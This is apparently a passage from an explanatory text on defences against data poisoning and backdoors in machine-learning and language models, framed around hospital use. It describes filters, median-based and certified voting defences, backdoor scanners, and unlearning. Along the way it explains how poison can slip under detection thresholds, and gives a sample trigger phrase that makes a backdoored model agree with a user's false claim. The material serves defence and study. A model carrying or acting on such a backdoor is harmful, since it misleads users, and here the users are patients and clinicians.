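Hashes and origin records can't expose a medical article that was fake from the day it appeared on the web. A developer has to examine the data or the model itself to deal with that kind of poison. Li and colleagues group the technical defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some reduce the poison's effect during training, and some test the finished model.

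### Filtering out suspicious examples

The simplest filters check each example separately. In the blood-test model, the false values of 14 labelled A stand out because the true class A values are all near 2. For text, a filter can measure perplexity, which rises when a nonsense trigger word appears in an ordinary sentence.

Other filters use the model's internal responses. The developer trains a model on the unchecked data, then runs every example through it and records the features the model extracts. Among the X-rays labelled "healthy", those with a hidden trigger may form a separate cluster, because the model arrives at the label differently. The developer deletes that cluster and retrains the model.

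Both methods need a detectable difference between poisoned and clean examples, and an attacker can make that difference small. Suppose the clinic rejects any class A value above 5. False values of exactly 5 pass the filter. Two of them move the boundary only from 4 to 4.25, but eight move it to about 4.7. Clean-label poison, whose labels all look correct, is generally harder to detect than poison with changed labels, according to Fendley and colleagues. A fluent paragraph that recommends the wrong drug can also go undetected because its perplexity is normal.

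A stricter filter catches more poisoned data but also discards more clean data. Suppose 250 of a hospital's million X-rays are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean images. It flags 225 poisoned images and about 10,000 clean ones. A radiologist who spent a minute on each flagged image would need about 170 hours to review them all.

Deleting 10,000 X-rays at random would do little harm, but a filter flags unusual ones, such as those of patients with rare diseases. If 1,000 of the X-rays show a rare disease and the filter flags half of them, the model loses 500 examples that are hard to replace. It may then miss that disease, a failure an attacker might have wanted. In a preprint on hospital AI, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) include the serious harm of wrongly flagging real medical data among their criteria for judging a defence.

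### Using medians in place of means

Robust statistics keep all the data but limit the influence of any one example. Suppose the ten true class A values are 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 2, 2, 2.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.7. Their mean is 2, and so is their median, the middle of the sorted list. After the attacker adds two values of 14, the mean is 4, but the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh of twelve values:

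(2 + 2.2) / 2 = 2.1

The median of class B is 6, so the boundary is at (2.1 + 6)/2 = 4.05, and no patient gets the wrong result. When the boundary was calculated from means, it was at 5 and two B patients got the wrong result. The median-based boundary would still be 4.05 if the false values were a million instead of 14.

The attacker can still succeed with enough false values. Nine would raise the median to 3.7 and the boundary to 4.85, which would misclassify the same two patients. Ten would put the median between 3.7 and 14 and make the model useless. Even without an attack, if the measurements follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more patients than the mean to estimate the centre equally precisely.

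A large neural network has no class means to replace, but developers can cap how much any one example changes the weights in a single step, or leave out the examples with the largest errors. These methods should work less well against backdoors. A median is safe because the correct values outnumber the false ones, but in the blood-test model with a trigger, only the attacker's examples contain the trigger, so no clean examples counteract their effect on its weight.

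### Extreme updates from one hospital

The same idea applies to federated learning. When four hospitals reported a class A mean of 2 and a dishonest one reported 12, the average was 4. The median would be 2 no matter what the dishonest hospital reported. For a neural network, the coordinator can take the median of each weight's change, or discard the updates that are farthest from the rest. Computer scientists call such methods Byzantine-robust, after a puzzle in which some generals are traitors.

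These methods fail if most of the hospitals are dishonest. They also conflict with encryption that lets the coordinator see only the total of the updates, because it can't calculate a median from a total.

An honest hospital can also send an extreme update. Suppose only one of the five treats a certain rare cancer. Its update changes the weights that help to recognise that cancer, while the other four updates barely change them. Averaging would keep a fifth of the change, but the median is close to zero, so the shared model never learns to recognise the disease.

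Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a compromised hospital makes a shared model misclassify rare cancers. Taking the median of the hospitals' updates would probably stop that attack, but it would also exclude the hospital whose patient data could train the model to recognise those cancers. If the group includes a second specialist hospital, the coordinator could ask it to test the unusual update on its own patient data.

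### A guarantee by majority vote

None of these defences tells a doctor whether poison changed a particular diagnosis. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to rule that out for some predictions, an example of certified robustness. It has three steps:

1. Software assigns each training example to one of, say, 1,000 parts. The choice depends only on the example itself, so adding a new example does not move any of the others. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.
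2. The developer trains a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. All 1,000 models classify each new case, and the class with the most votes wins.

An inserted example enters one part and can therefore change one vote. If 700 models vote "healthy" and 300 vote "pneumonia", each changed vote takes one from the first total and adds one to the second, which narrows the gap of 400 by two. After 199 insertions the result is still at least 501 to 499. The attacker needs 200 to force a tie, or 201 if ties go to "healthy". In general, the prediction is safe against

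(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

insertions, rounded down, or slightly fewer if the winner would lose a tie.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new one to another. The 700–300 vote therefore withstands only about 100 alterations. A 510–490 vote withstands at most ten insertions.

The hospital can use this guarantee even if its training data is already poisoned. If its training set gives a vote of 700 to 300, and an attacker inserted at most 199 of the examples, the same models trained without those examples would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

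### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from a thousandth of the data, so it is much weaker than a model trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were still classified correctly.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
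| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, because the vote was wrong for more than half |

Models can easily learn to classify digits from 50 examples, but photographs are harder. When the photograph training data was split into 1,000 parts, the models trained on each part were right 23% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. X-rays are presumably closer to photographs in difficulty.

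Much less accuracy is lost if the hospital trusts its images and doubts only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. This way, a vote of 1,000 models was 89% accurate on the photographs, and the results for at least half of the test images withstood 392 flipped labels.

### How far the guarantees had come by 2026

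Later work improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several models. The basic guarantee assumes one poisoned example can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses the models' internal workings to calculate the most damage false labels could do. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

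Robustness to poisoning is harder to guarantee for language models, because one changed token can alter everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting method to text and distinguished between "stability", which means that no token changes, and "validity", which means only that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee and is often what matters.

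In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of requests for software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model (about a billion weights) on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to obtain a different valid tool call. By voting, the 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

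Guarantees for longer text were much weaker. With 20 models trained on people's preferences and nine poisoned examples, the basic vote could guarantee an average of at most half a token of unchanged text. Voting did better in practice than it could guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any guarantee covered, the most successful attack worked 49% of the time on a single model and 6% of the time on the vote.

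These results apply only to fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in its weights could change all 500 votes at once. To protect pretraining in the same way, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of models on separate data, and each would be a poor language model.

### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A hospital that downloads a model usually has no access to its training data, so it can only test the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor the hospital might have to find. A model learns to answer "Lima" when a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, but to agree with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

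Nobody can find such a phrase by trying every possibility. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, narrow the search by making the model reveal the trigger. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
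2. It collects fragments that recur in this text.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the effects that triggers tend to have. For example, the model's output becomes more predictable and differs from its usual answer.
4. It reports a backdoor if one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On a site with thousands of models, even a 5% rate would mean hundreds of clean models wrongly flagged.

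The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean training made their backdoor more specific to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for this deliberately. The scanner's last step checks only for repeated output or insecure code, so a hospital worried about wrong doses would need a different check.

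Other tests check for triggers while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that write by filling in blanks rather than one token after another. On clean models, it flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the setting. At those rates, a detector screening 10,000 harmless requests a day would raise 520 to 760 false alarms.

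A method that detects a trigger may not provide a way to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that switched a model's output from English to French or German. They used patterns inside the model to identify prompts containing a trigger almost perfectly, but those patterns did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns did stop it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but a hospital using a poisoned model would not.

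### Comparing models

An attacker may poison only one of two models trained on different data, and the two should then disagree on the cases the attacker targeted. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models in hospitals and treating disagreement among them as a warning.

Honest models disagree too. If two models each classify 90% of X-rays correctly as "healthy" or "pneumonia", and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on

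2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%

of all X-rays. That is useful for choosing which scans a radiologist should check, but it is a poor alarm for poisoning. Models that learned from the same web pages may also share the same poison and agree on the wrong answer.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first reduce the ordinary differences between the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of everyday prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ.

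One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this model, while a random order would have scored 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the method scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An attacker who trained the suspect to resemble the public model could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

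The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers by hand. The method ranks prompts for any model, poisoned or clean, so a person still has to decide whether the top prompts are evidence of poisoning.

### Tracing an output to training examples

When someone notices a wrong answer, a developer can look for the training examples that caused it. In the poisoned blood-test model, with the boundary at 5, a class B patient with a value of 4.8 is classified as A. Leaving out one of the false 14s moves the boundary to about 4.55 and corrects the result. Leaving out any one of the true class A values raises the boundary slightly, so the 14s are the likely cause.

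It can also miss them. A class B patient with a value of 4.5 also gets the result A, and that changes only if both 14s are left out, because either one alone keeps the boundary above 4.5.

Retraining a large network once for every example would take an impractical amount of computation. Influence functions instead use the finished model's weights to estimate the effect of leaving an example out. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned images, including correctly labeled ones, so that a developer can remove their effect. For language models, the classical version requires a lot of computation, and it can be unstable in deep networks, according to *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025). Tracing also can't begin until someone has noticed a suspicious answer, which may never happen with a well-hidden backdoor.

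### Retraining and its cost

Once a developer has found the poisoned examples, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain, because the new model never processes them. Other repairs are attempts to approximate this result.

How much training the developer has to repeat depends on where the poison entered. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues did this in ten hours on one graphics processor, for a model with 8 billion weights and a dataset of about 57,000 examples. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat the pretraining, which can take months, and then every later round of training.

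### Attempts at unlearning

"Machine unlearning" means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. A common method adjusts the model's weights to make it worse at reproducing the bad examples, while continuing normal training on good ones. Zhao and colleagues refined this method by making the most influential examples count more.

Researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 8,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, so that trigger phrases made it answer with science fiction. Then they tried to undo the damage with about 40 of the poisoned examples and 120 clean ones.

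| Treatment | Replies to trigger phrases that followed the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Brief further training on clean examples only | 86% |
| Simple unlearning | 25% |
| RapidUn | 15% |
| Repeating the fine-tuning without the poison | 5% |

The remaining 5% is probably noise in the test, which searched replies for keywords, since the retrained model had never been given the poison.

On the larger dataset, RapidUn took 0.13 hours and retraining took ten, a 77-fold speedup that Zhao and colleagues emphasise. But RapidUn lowered the attack's success rate by only 29 percentage points, while retraining lowered it by 97. At least two-thirds of triggered replies must still have followed the attack after RapidUn. A hospital that could spare ten hours would have little reason to choose the faster method.

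*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test of unlearning, in which eight methods were given the complete list of poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. None could undo all the kinds of attack tested on image classifiers and language models. One of these "attacks" was a harmless tracer, random noise too faint to see, added to some training images. A model that had truly forgotten those images would show no more correlation with that noise than with fresh noise.

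*MUBox* (2025) found that results also vary with the attack and the amount of poison. In its tests on an image classifier trained with flipped labels, one method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when the model had to forget 2,500 examples, but not when it had to forget 5,000.

Unlearning that seems complete may not last. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a language model forget a set of ordinary facts until it got none of them right. They then trained it on a tenth of those facts, and in the worst case its accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. Even harmless further training brought back some of the forgotten facts in most of the models. The effects of poisoning might return in the same way when a hospital fine-tunes a repaired model, though this experiment did not test that.

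### When some of the poison is still missing

Retraining removes only the poison that the developer has found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was corrupt, and retraining without 80% of the corrupt examples was not enough to remove their effect. The problem is worse for backdoors that require a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data. If an attacker planted 1,500 documents and the developer found 80% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

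Unlearning can work better than retraining when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. The same paper reports that one method, which weakens the weights most important to the bad examples, removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on that method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Backdoors may be easier to remove than other kinds of poisoning, because a few examples are enough to show which weights respond to the trigger. False claims about a vaccine, for example, have no trigger and may affect many of the same weights as true claims.
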